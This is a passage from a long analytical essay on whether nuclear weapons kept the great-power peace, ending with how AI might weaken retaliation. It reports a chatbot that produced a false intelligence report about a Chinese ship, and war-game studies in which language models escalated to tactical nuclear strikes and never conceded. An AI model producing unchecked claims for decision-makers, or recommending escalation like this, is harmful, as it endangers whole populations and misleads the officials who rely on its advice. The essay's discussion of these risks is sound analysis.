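| World wars only | 2 | 1.2 | 29% |

Eighty years of peace would have a 1-in-250 chance at the higher rate of war, so it would be reasonable to suspect that something changed in 1945. If the lower rate is right, the chance is slightly better than 1 in 4, and there is little to explain.

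Neither rate is clearly right. The higher one includes a border fight between Japan and the Soviet Union in 1938, while the lower one leaves out the Crimean and Franco-Prussian wars. The tenth war on the list is the Korean War, in which American, British and French troops fought China from 1950. If China counts as a major power by then, as it does in the standard data, the great powers have fought one war since 1945. At the higher rate, the chance of no more than one war in eighty years is e^−5.5 × (1 + 5.5), or about 2.6 per cent. Nye counts ten general wars in about four centuries. At that rate, the chance of eighty years without one is about 14 per cent.

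Wars between great powers were becoming rarer for three centuries before Hiroshima, although the worst of them were becoming much deadlier. Goldstein's *Data Analysis 3* reproduces a list by the political scientist Jack Levy of 64 such wars from 1495 to 1975. Of these, 27 began before 1600, 17 in the seventeenth century, 10 in the eighteenth and 5 in the nineteenth. Levy once estimated from five centuries of experience that a 44-year peace had only a 0.5 per cent chance. That figure exaggerates how surprising such a peace was in the twentieth century, because it includes the sixteenth century, when these wars were much more common.

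Siverson and Ward added that there were fewer opportunities for war after 1945. About 20 pairs of major powers could have fought each other in an average year between 1871 and 1913, compared with about 12 between 1947 and 2000. They put the chance of a 42-year peace between any given pair at about one in three. Britain and France, for example, stayed at peace from 1816 to 1940 despite two arms races and a British programme of coastal forts against a French invasion. But Siverson and Ward counted every overlapping 42-year period, so this one long peace enters the total 84 times. One pair is also more likely to stay at peace than every pair at once.

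### How long a peace must last

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), which restates results he first published in 2018, Aaron Clauset asked whether war in general had changed. He used a standard list of 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Large wars, which he defined as the deadliest quarter (at least 26,625 deaths), began every 6.2 years on average up to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003.

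Clauset tested whether chance could explain the difference by keeping the real dates of the wars and repeatedly giving each one a size drawn at random from the real sizes. About 62 per cent of the resulting histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, which was as quiet as the period after 1940. He then projected the post-war pattern forward and found that it would have to last about a hundred years beyond 2003 to be statistically distinguishable from chance. Even if no large war broke out anywhere after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

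Quiet periods carry little information because wars vary enormously in size. In Clauset's model, a war as deadly as the Second World War happens about once every 161 years, so eighty years without another is more likely than not.

Clauset's test is poorly suited to the question of nuclear peace, however, because it covers wars throughout the world. The war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s counts as evidence against a long peace, although no great powers fought each other in it. If nuclear weapons had ended wars between great powers but had no effect on other wars, the change might barely show in his results. Clauset accepts that something may have changed after 1945, as long as the change was not dramatic.

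Other statisticians do find a change, and *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites several studies that place it around 1950 or 1965. A change around 1965 would fit the arrival of mutual vulnerability, while one around 1950 would fit the Soviet bomb, but also NATO and the recovery of western Europe. The date alone therefore does not identify the cause.

People have read too much into long periods of peace before. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, quotes the Victorian historian Henry Buckle, who was impressed that "we had remained at peace for nearly forty years" before the Crimean War. The Pentagon made a similar argument in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, with a graph in which wartime deaths were a smaller share of world population after 1945 than at any time since 1600. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) reports that analysts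 could not reproduce the graph from its stated source, and that its bars covered periods of different lengths. In a corrected version, the years after 1945 looked like many earlier ones, and low death rates usually followed major wars whatever weapons existed.

### Comparing pairs of countries

Researchers can also treat each pair of countries in each year as one observation, and estimate how the odds of war depend on whether neither, one or both have nuclear weapons. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that war was much less likely when both countries had them, but that disputes and wars were more likely when only one did.

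Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller (2013) reran the analysis with Rauchhaus's data and code. The results implied that two nuclear-armed countries were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Bell and Miller blamed this figure on a computational error. Such enormous numbers can arise when one group in the data contains no wars. The usual kind of regression then has no finite answer, because the fit keeps improving slightly as the estimated effect grows, and the reported figure depends on where the software stops. A single war in the group would make the estimate finite. For pairs of nuclear-armed countries, the only real candidate is the fighting between India and Pakistan near Kargil in 1999.

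Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used what they considered a better method and found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight each other in wars than other pairs of states. They thought nuclear states had other reasons to avoid war with each other, since a conventional war between great powers is very destructive and most nuclear states are far apart. They accepted that nuclear weapons might still deter some kinds of war, such as wars of conquest. Because nuclear states have fought at most one war with each other, the lack of a statistically significant difference does not rule out a large effect.

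Kyungwon Suh (2022), in *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, reanalysed the evidence and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In his results, nuclear-armed states were less likely to be involved in military disputes, whether or not the opponent also had nuclear weapons, and were no more likely to start them. He objected to Bell and Miller's pooling of all pairs of states, because two neighbours with a disputed border differ from two distant countries in many ways that the data do not record.

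Selection effects make these disagreements hard to settle. Countries in danger are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so the weapons can appear to cause conflicts that came before them. Leaders who expect a nuclear-armed rival to stand firm may also avoid a crisis, so data on crises leave out these successes of deterrence and overrepresent unusually determined challengers. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, tried to correct for two selection effects in a study of all international crises from 1945 to 2000. They found that opponents of nuclear states were slower to turn to violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises happened.

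There are also very few useful cases. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, which makes 36 pairs, but many of these, such as Israel and North Korea, are poor tests because the two countries would be unlikely to fight anyway. Five pairs have been serious rivals while both were armed: the United States with Russia and with China, China with Russia and with India, and India with Pakistan. Together they have had roughly 250 years in which they could have fought. If each pair would have fought once every 50 years without nuclear weapons, the expected number of wars is about five, and the chance of seeing one or none is about 4 per cent. If each would have fought once every 200 years, that chance is about 64 per cent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often these rivals would have fought without nuclear weapons, which Waltz and Mueller disagree about.

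Three pairs of rivals fought wars before both sides had nuclear weapons, and none has fought on that scale since both acquired them. The United States and China fought in Korea before China had the bomb. India and China fought in 1962, before either had it, and India and Pakistan fought in 1947, 1965 and 1971. This is some evidence for Waltz and Jervis, but it is weak because there are only three pairs and much else changed over the same decades, including China's growing dependence on trade.

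### Safe enough for a small war

Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, pointed out in 1965 that a stable nuclear balance could make smaller wars more likely. If two countries are confident that neither will risk nuclear war, either may think it safe to fight with ordinary weapons. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. Rusk had raised much the same worry with Kennedy in 1963.

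*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) turns the idea into a formal model. Each side's temptation to strike first depends on how well the other could retaliate and on what each expects the other to do. The stronger the temptation, the less likely a conventional war, because any fighting might set off a nuclear attack. Secure second-strike forces remove that danger and so make conventional fighting safer.

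The statistical studies disagree here too. Rauchhaus found support for the paradox, but Bell and Miller found almost none once they controlled for how often a pair of states had fought before both had nuclear weapons. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) attribute the mixed results to data that left out indirect conflicts. When they added these conflicts, they found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to have them. The boundary between direct and indirect conflict can be blurred. In an early example, Soviet pilots secretly flew against Americans in the Korean War, and neither government wanted to publicise it.

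Two direct clashes illustrate the paradox. On 2 March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao Island in the Ussuri River and killed about thirty of them. A larger battle followed on 15 March. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 but had no missile that could reach Moscow. That August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. In September the Soviet and Chinese premiers, Alexei Kosygin and Zhou Enlai, met at Beijing airport, and border talks began the next month. Chinese leaders still feared a surprise attack so much that many left the capital before the talks opened.

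China had attacked a far stronger nuclear power, which deterrence was supposed to prevent. Good Authority describes the optimists' view that getting the bomb arguably made China's foreign policy more cautious. If so, the change was slow, because the ambush came more than four years after China's first nuclear test. But both governments stopped well short of a general war, and the Soviet nuclear threat seems to have helped bring China to the talks.

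The other clash began in the spring of 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons. Pakistani soldiers posing as local militants occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India drove them back with infantry, artillery and air strikes, but ordered its aircraft not to cross the line. In July, after meeting President Clinton, Pakistan's prime minister agreed to withdraw. By India's count, more than 500 of its soldiers died. Pakistani losses are disputed, so it is uncertain whether total deaths passed 1,000, the number researchers usually require to call a conflict a war.

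Nuclear weapons may have encouraged Pakistan to take the posts at Kargil and discouraged India from widening the war. India showed less restraint in May 2025, when the two countries fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones, and India struck targets well beyond Kashmir.

Mueller's theory does not account well for these clashes. China and Pakistan both had territorial grievances, so contentment does not explain why the fighting stayed small. Fear of nuclear war explains it better, but that fear evidently did not prevent the killing of hundreds of people. In both cases, the side that began the fighting had guessed correctly that it could do so without starting a nuclear war.

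### Fear without threats

In *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein thought that fear of nuclear war had made leaders cautious, but that deterrence as a strategy, meaning threats, alerts and arms build-ups, had often made matters worse. Writers on deterrence usually don't separate the two. In Lebow and Stein's account, American missiles in Turkey and public claims of American superiority helped push Khrushchev into sending missiles to Cuba.

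Lebow and Stein's other main case was the Middle East war of October 1973, when the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide to stop Brezhnev from sending troops to Egypt. From interviews with former Soviet officials, they concluded that Brezhnev had not intended to send any, and that the alert mainly angered and puzzled the Politburo. If they are right, the crystal-ball effect, in which leaders are cautious because they can foresee the destruction of a nuclear war, did more for peace than the threats did. But two crises are little evidence for that conclusion, and officials remembering events twenty years later may have preferred not to admit that American threats had worked.

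Nina Tannenwald studied a different restraint in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). The United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, even though North Vietnam had none to retaliate with. She argued that officials had come to see using them as illegitimate, and that even those who disliked this attitude had to take it into account. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, complained about the taboo as early as 1953. Sceptics reply that North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies and few targets worth an atomic bomb. The public may not share the taboo. In a survey published in 2017, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that a majority of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

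The taboo against using nuclear weapons can explain why wars stayed non-nuclear, but not why the great powers avoided fighting each other at all. If everyone trusted the taboo completely, conventional war between the great powers would be less frightening. Nobody knows whether the taboo would survive one violation. Scouras suggests that the reaction to a single use might even strengthen it, though he calls the idea highly speculative.

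### The autumn of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Soviet forces could by then launch within minutes, and their plans called for launching if they detected an attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, reported the warning as a false alarm. He did not think an American attack would begin with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently set off sensors designed to detect rocket flames.

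Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors would probably have waited for ground radar to confirm the warning. The false alarm would have caused a war only if several more mistakes had followed. But it came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, when both governments expected the worst of each other, and another officer might have reported the warning as real.

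Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In response, the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. A secret review for President George H. W. Bush concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger" without realising it. The review gave some of the credit for preventing escalation to Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Germany who had advised against matching the Soviet alert. The historian Simon Miles disputed the danger in 2020, arguing from eastern European archives and other records that Soviet leaders knew they were watching an exercise and never expected an attack. In *How Dangerous?* (2020), Francis Gavin likewise considers the Cuban missile crisis arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war.

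Even if Able Archer was less dangerous than people once believed, the satellite alarm shows that fear does not always make war less likely. Fear of retaliation discourages deliberate attacks, but governments that fear being disarmed keep missiles ready to launch on warning, and a false alarm from a faulty satellite can then start a war that no leader would choose.

Eighty years without nuclear war are weak evidence of how large this danger was. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for eighty years would have been 45 per cent. At 3.7 per cent a year, it would still have been one in twenty. Expert estimates don't narrow the range much. Scouras notes that Kennedy put the odds of war over Cuba at between one in three and even, while Bundy later put them at no more than one in 100. Gavin points out that historians have read millions of pages about the First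 World War without agreeing on its causes, and that explaining why a war never happened is even harder.

### What studies could add to Hiroshima

It is therefore reasonable to think that nuclear weapons helped keep the peace, but this is unproven. Even if they did, they could have done so without any expert studies. Viner and Brodie worked out most of the logic of deterrence from the first two bombs alone, and no study is known to have prompted Malenkov's warning about the end of civilisation.

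But photographs and test films could not show whether a surprise attack would destroy the enemy's weapons before the enemy could use them. If anything, Hiroshima suggested that the side that used nuclear weapons first would win. Finding out whether this was still true required calculating which weapons would survive an attack. If studies helped keep the peace, they most likely did so by persuading a government tempted to strike first that retaliation would ruin it anyway.

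Some leaders knew what the bomb could do but had little expert analysis of a full nuclear war, so their behavior can help separate the two influences. Mao Zedong called the atomic bomb a paper tiger in 1946. In 1957 he told other communist leaders in Moscow that if half of humanity died in a nuclear war, the other half would remain. As far as is known, he never received anything like an American net evaluation. Yet his government took the Soviet threats of 1969 seriously enough to disperse its leaders and open talks. This suggests that a plausible threat from a nuclear power can restrain a leader even without detailed studies, although it is only one case, and Mao may have been less indifferent to nuclear war than he sounded.

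When the Soviet General Staff suppressed the findings of its 1972 exercise, it unintentionally provided another test of whether restraint depended on accurate studies. If it did, restraint should have weakened over the following decade. It apparently weakened among the planners, but the political leaders did not act as if they had become more willing to fight. Perhaps they had never needed the studies, or perhaps the 1972 briefing had a lasting effect on them. Either explanation fits their behaviour, so the episode can't show which is correct.

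Better evidence would be a diary or a set of minutes showing that a leader considered a first strike, heard an estimate of the enemy weapons that would survive it, and then dropped the idea for that reason. Films of hydrogen bombs or general dread could not have supplied such an estimate. The record on Kennedy comes closest, but the tape of his December 1962 budget meeting does not show whether a study had led him to doubt that a first strike could work.

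## Whether mutual vulnerability still holds, and what AI does to it

A leader tempted to strike first today has the same two reasons for restraint as in the Cold War. Nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and the strike would probably miss some of the weapons the enemy could use to retaliate. Since 1991, scientists have learned more about what a nuclear war would do, while better missiles and sensors have made those weapons easier to find and destroy. Artificial intelligence (AI) may make finding and destroying them easier still.

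### Soot, harvests and a panel of 21

Later studies of nuclear winter, using better climate models, found that even a small war might do worldwide harm. In 2007 Brian Toon, one of the scientists behind the 1983 estimates, joined Alan Robock and others to simulate a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on cities. In the simulation, about 5 million tonnes of soot rose high into the atmosphere and stayed there for years.

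In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues extended the calculation to crops, livestock and fisheries, assuming that countries would stop trading food. They calculated that with 5 million tonnes of soot, about 255 million people would lack food by the end of the second year. With 150 million tonnes, their figure for a war between the United States and Russia, more than 5 billion would.

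These results depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which is still disputed. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires in more detail and found that far less soot would rise that high, so a war between India and Pakistan would hardly cool the planet. Robock's group replied that Reisner's team had modelled an American suburb, which has much less to burn than a dense South Asian city.

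A US National Academies committee traced the effects of nuclear weapons through fires, smoke and climate to crops and society in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review for Congress. It found large gaps in knowledge in this sequence and called for more research and systematic comparison of models instead of offering one forecast.

The United Nations has begun its own assessment of the effects of nuclear war, through an independent scientific panel that the General Assembly voted to create in December 2024. The UN says its last broad study of this kind dates from 1988. The panel's task is to examine the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war at every scale from local to planetary, over days, weeks and decades, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

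The panel has 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Its chair is Ana María Cetto Kramis, a physicist and, according to TWAS, a former deputy director-general of the International Atomic Energy Agency. New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact* names another member, Manvendra Dubey, an atmospheric scientist at Los Alamos. The panel first met in September 2025, with funding from Ireland and New Zealand. Its report is due in 2027.

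Only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against the resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. China voted for it, and the United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea abstained. So eight of the nine nuclear-armed states, whose leaders would most need to read the panel's report, declined to support it. A government may have many reasons not to support a UN panel, so the vote does not show that these eight doubt how terrible a nuclear war would be.

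Tomonaga, the panel's deputy chair, survived the atomic bombings. In Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*, he says the panel hopes to influence nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". Even Xia's worst case falls well short of extinction, and overstating the danger would give sceptical governments an easy reason to dismiss the panel's report.

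### When larger numbers stop mattering

Knowing what a nuclear war would do restrains leaders only if they fear it, and fewer people now remember being afraid. The Stanford campus once had 50 fallout shelters designed for 50,000 people. When the Hoover Institution held a public panel on nuclear weapons there around 2019, few undergraduates came.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin think the difficulty goes deeper than fading memory. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), their article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes "psychic numbing", the failure of feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. Researchers asked nearly 3,000 American adults to imagine a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no more American troops killed. The strike was supported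 by 31.6 per cent of respondents who read that it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent of those who read that it would kill 2 million.

When respondents later saw both options together, support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1 per cent. But the share who supported using either bomb rose to 40 per cent, because 100,000 deaths now looked moderate. That rise should worry anyone who prepares options for a president, since including an extreme attack can make a smaller but still terrible one easier to choose.

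The experiment tests the nuclear taboo more than it tests MAD. Iran had no nuclear weapons in the scenario, so participants did not have to weigh the loss of American cities, and people may be less numb to deaths at home than to deaths abroad.

### Accurate missiles and fewer places to hide

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, argued in 2006 that the era of MAD was ending. Russia had far fewer missiles, bombers and submarines than the Soviet Union, while American weapons had kept improving. In their model, a surprise American attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian weapon that could reach the United States.

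"The New Era of Counterforce" generalised the argument in 2017. Governments protect their retaliatory forces by hardening them, hiding them and building many of them. Lieber and Press argued that accurate weapons defeat hardening, modern sensors defeat hiding, and arms cuts since the Cold War had left fewer targets.

A standard formula shows why accuracy matters so much. If a warhead must land within a distance R to destroy a silo, and half of all warheads land within a distance CEP ("circular error probable") of their aim point, one warhead that works destroys the silo with probability

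1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²).

Suppose a warhead can destroy its target from up to 200 metres away (the distance R), and its typical miss is also 200 metres. One warhead then has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the target, and two have a 75 per cent chance. If engineers halve the typical miss to 100 metres, a single warhead has a 94 per cent chance. To gain as much from a bigger explosion, they would have to make it about eight times as powerful, because R grows only with the cube root of the yield.

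Accurate weapons can also be less powerful and explode in the air, which greatly reduces fallout. Lieber and Press thought this made counterforce strikes more usable, since the prospect of killing millions of bystanders had been one restraint on them.

Critics replied that a favourable model is a poor basis for such a gamble. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter argued in 2016 that the United States could not expect to keep a significant ability to limit the damage China could do, and that trying to would make a crisis more dangerous. Some historical evidence supports Lieber and Press. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised, though never good enough to find them all. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made this point in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, citing research by Austin Long and Brendan Green.

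Strategists call a first strike that destroys every enemy weapon a splendid first strike. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the chances are independent, it has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all (0.99 to the hundredth power). If the chance for each launcher rises to 99.9 per cent, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 90 per cent. In practice the chances would not be independent, because the same clever disguise could save many launchers at once, or a stolen code could expose them all.

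The dispute is partly about what counts as success, which better technology does not settle. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal achieves little, because the remaining tenth would still devastate the attacker. The American government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. McNamara had the same argument with his generals.

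### No limits on the largest arsenals

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that strategic arsenals now have no binding limits for the first time since 1972. The treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for inspections, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

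The nine nuclear states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and Russia and the United States owned about 83 per cent of them, according to figures from the Stockholm institute SIPRI reported in Infostart's *Veszélyes fordulat* (2026). About 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert. The total is still falling as governments dismantle old warheads, but the number ready for use is rising. Dnews' *«Καμπανάκι» για την αύξηση του αριθμού των πυρηνικών όπλων* reports a count by Norwegian People's Aid and the Federation of American Scientists of 4,012 deployed warheads, 108 more than a year earlier.

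China never accepted limits under these treaties. In 2021 researchers studying commercial satellite photographs found roughly 300 new missile silos in its deserts. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 warheads and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. A government that had read Lieber and Press might well build such a force, because an attacker would have to find and hit far more targets. The same force would also be useful for deterring the United States from defending Taiwan, and observers cannot tell from the silos which purpose China has in mind.

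The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and later placed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, mainly to defend against North Korea. In May 2025 President Trump announced Golden Dome, a much larger defence with interceptors in space, and put its cost at $175 billion. According to Winter-Levy, a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

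### Submarines and missile trucks

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2025) consider what would happen if one country were first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They discuss the AI commentator Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, will find an enemy's nuclear weapons with advanced sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. If he is right, they write, a country with superintelligence could demand tribute from the others or annex large parts of the world.

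They are not sure that he is right. Nuclear weapons rely on simple, old technology, and nobody can hack them directly because they are not connected to a network. In their interview, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology and national security at the White House, describe three ways AI could weaken retaliation: by finding the weapons, by cutting leaders off from them, or by stopping the missiles in flight.

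Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that some have collided without detecting each other. An AI system might combine faint clues that no analyst could connect, such as a distorted magnetic field, a slight wake visible from space and a trace of sound. Underwater drones could gather more clues. But covering an ocean would take an enormous number of sensors, some in waters the defender patrols, and the defender can play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be enough to ruin the attacker.

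Missile trucks, on which Russia and China rely heavily, are more exposed. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and AI is good at sorting this kind of material. An attacker could disable a truck without knowing exactly where it was by covering the area it could have reached with nuclear explosions. That area grows with the square of the time since the attacker last saw the truck. Suppose the truck can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, and each warhead can disable it within 3 kilometres.

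| Minutes between last sighting and explosion | Area where the truck could be | Warheads needed, ignoring overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 km² | 2 |
| 15 | 314 km² | 12 |
| 30 | 1,257 km² | 45 |

No attacker has enough warheads to use 45 on each truck, but one might have enough to use two. The defender has cheap countermeasures, such as driving twice as fast, which quadruples the area in which a truck could be. Lalwani also mentions decoy trucks and netting over roads, neither of which requires advanced AI. In a war, the defender could also attack the satellites.

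### Orders and interceptors

The second route is to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the forces. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, bunkers, aircraft and radio links. AI could help an attacker track mobile command posts but would not help much against a bunker 700 metres underground, which might survive a direct hit.

Winter-Levy finds cyberattack both the most plausible threat and the hardest to judge. An intruder would probably have to stay inside the enemy's networks for a long time and could not test the attack on the real system. If discovered, the intrusion could look like the start of a war. Even a successful attack might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the captain to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter,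 or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

Missile defence, the third route, requires interceptors to hit hundreds of objects travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, within half an hour of launch. AI could help most by telling warheads from decoys. But it would have to learn the difference from data on enemy missile tests, and an enemy who knew this could stage misleading tests. Decoys also often cost much less than interceptors, so the defender faces the same cost problem that McNamara's analysts found in 1964. An attacker could also avoid missile defences with a weapon like Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing to cross an ocean.

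These reasons are persuasive if AI improves gradually, because the defender then has time to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident about a sudden leap. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether one country turns AI progress into a military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. Building new sensors all over the ocean would take years, and rivals would see it happening. They would not see a better program for reading existing satellite images, so they might not know that they needed to adapt.

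The attacker's leaders would still have to trust the AI. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. The president would have to risk his country's cities on that claim without being able to rehearse the attack.

Even if nuclear deterrence survives advances in AI, it may not prevent all wars. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country with AGI might win wars in places for which no rival would risk nuclear war, as the stability-instability paradox would suggest. Winter-Levy is more doubtful that technical superiority brings political control, and points to the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

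### Why the fear alone is dangerous

A government must believe it can destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons before it attacks, but the rival has reason to panic if it merely suspects that the attacker can do so. Uncertainty about whether AI makes such an attack possible can therefore restrain one government and frighten the other.

Consider a government that receives a warning of attack and must decide whether to fire before the missiles land. Let *q* be the probability that the warning is true, *C* the cost of firing at a country that had not attacked, and *D* the extra loss from waiting if the attack is real. Firing looks better when *q* × *D* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *C*, which means when

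*q* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

A government with safe submarines loses little by waiting. If waiting during a real attack would do a hundredth as much harm as firing on a false alarm, the government should fire only if it is more than 99 per cent sure that the attack is real. If it believes that it would lose every weapon by waiting, the two harms may seem equal, and the threshold falls to 50 per cent. This can happen even if the enemy's AI can't find the weapons, as long as the government believes it can. In 1983 Petrov had good reason to doubt the satellite warning of an American attack, but his superiors might have been less patient if they had believed that the Americans could find every Soviet missile.

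A frightened government can also take precautions that create new dangers. It might let junior commanders launch, which protects against an attack on the leadership but makes an unauthorised launch more likely. It might also have its missile trucks drive faster, which makes accidents more likely. Goldstein and Salib suggest that more countries might build dead-hand systems, or that a weak state might threaten to cause a nuclear winter by exploding a hidden stockpile on its own territory. Missile defence could not stop such an explosion, and no one could correct a false alarm once a dead-hand system had acted on it.

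Rivals would probably also build more weapons. Winter-Levy expects retaliatory forces to survive because governments will work hard to protect them, but he thinks the resulting arms race would itself be costly and frightening.

### A ship and a chatbot

AI could also contribute to a war by misinforming the people who advise leaders. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), in The Intercept, described an incident in the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, as one that could have led to human extinction. The story came from a CNN report of 18 September, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

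Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises CNN's account, based on four unnamed sources. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely and found the mistake.

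The other accounts, Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, repeat CNN's story and add no independent confirmation. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used.

If the account is accurate, the error was serious, but the headline goes further than the evidence. "It almost started a war" is one unnamed source's judgement of an operation to board a ship. In 1999, with no chatbot involved, intelligence officers misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and American aircraft bombed it. Three Chinese citizens died, but the two countries did not fight. In 2026, AI seems to have added a professional format, which led readers to trust a claim that nobody had checked.

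Slovic and Lin argue that accurate information can be dangerous too. In their hypothetical exercise, an AI system correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official reads this as a possible sign of preparation for an attack. But a government also moves its launchers when it fears being attacked. Better detection would give the official more of these ambiguous signals, and sooner, but would not help him determine which explanation was right.

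### Language models fight a nuclear war

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how large language models, the AI programs behind chatbots, behave in simulated nuclear crises. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Jacobs reports in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* that the scenarios included border disputes, competition for resources and threats to a state's survival. Each model chose from a ladder of actions that ran from diplomacy to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games with 329 turns and wrote about 780,000 words explaining their choices.

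Accounts of the main result conflict. Jacobs writes that at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, which would be 20 of the 21. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* applies that figure to nuclear strikes in one place and nuclear "signalling" in another. Zimo's Croatian report, *Britanska studija pokazuje da umjetna inteligencija bira nuklearnu eskalaciju*, says that both sides made nuclear threats in 95 per cent of games and that use was less common. Use was still frequent. Computer Weekly reports that Claude made tactical strikes in 86 per cent of games and GPT-5.2 in 79 per cent.

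All-out nuclear war was rare. According to Zimo, a model chose it deliberately once, and it happened twice by accident. No model surrendered or made a concession. When a model used tactical weapons, its opponent backed down only 18 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. This is worrying because a real missile warning also imposes a deadline.

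Twenty-one games is a small sample, and the companies have since released newer models. The AI models playing the games also had nothing to lose. Tong Zhao of Princeton suggested that AI models may not understand stakes as people do, and if so, their choices cannot show whether fear restrains human leaders. The results are more relevant to AI's use as an adviser. Payne and Zhao both doubt that any government will soon let AI control nuclear weapons, but they warn that commanders short of time may rely on its suggestions.

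Leo Keay thought Payne's scenarios were too abstract to show how a real war might escalate. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the Royal United Services Institute, he describes simulating a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war with China and Russia in 2035. He supplied an AI model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human war games, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. He ran the simulations hundreds of times under varying conditions.

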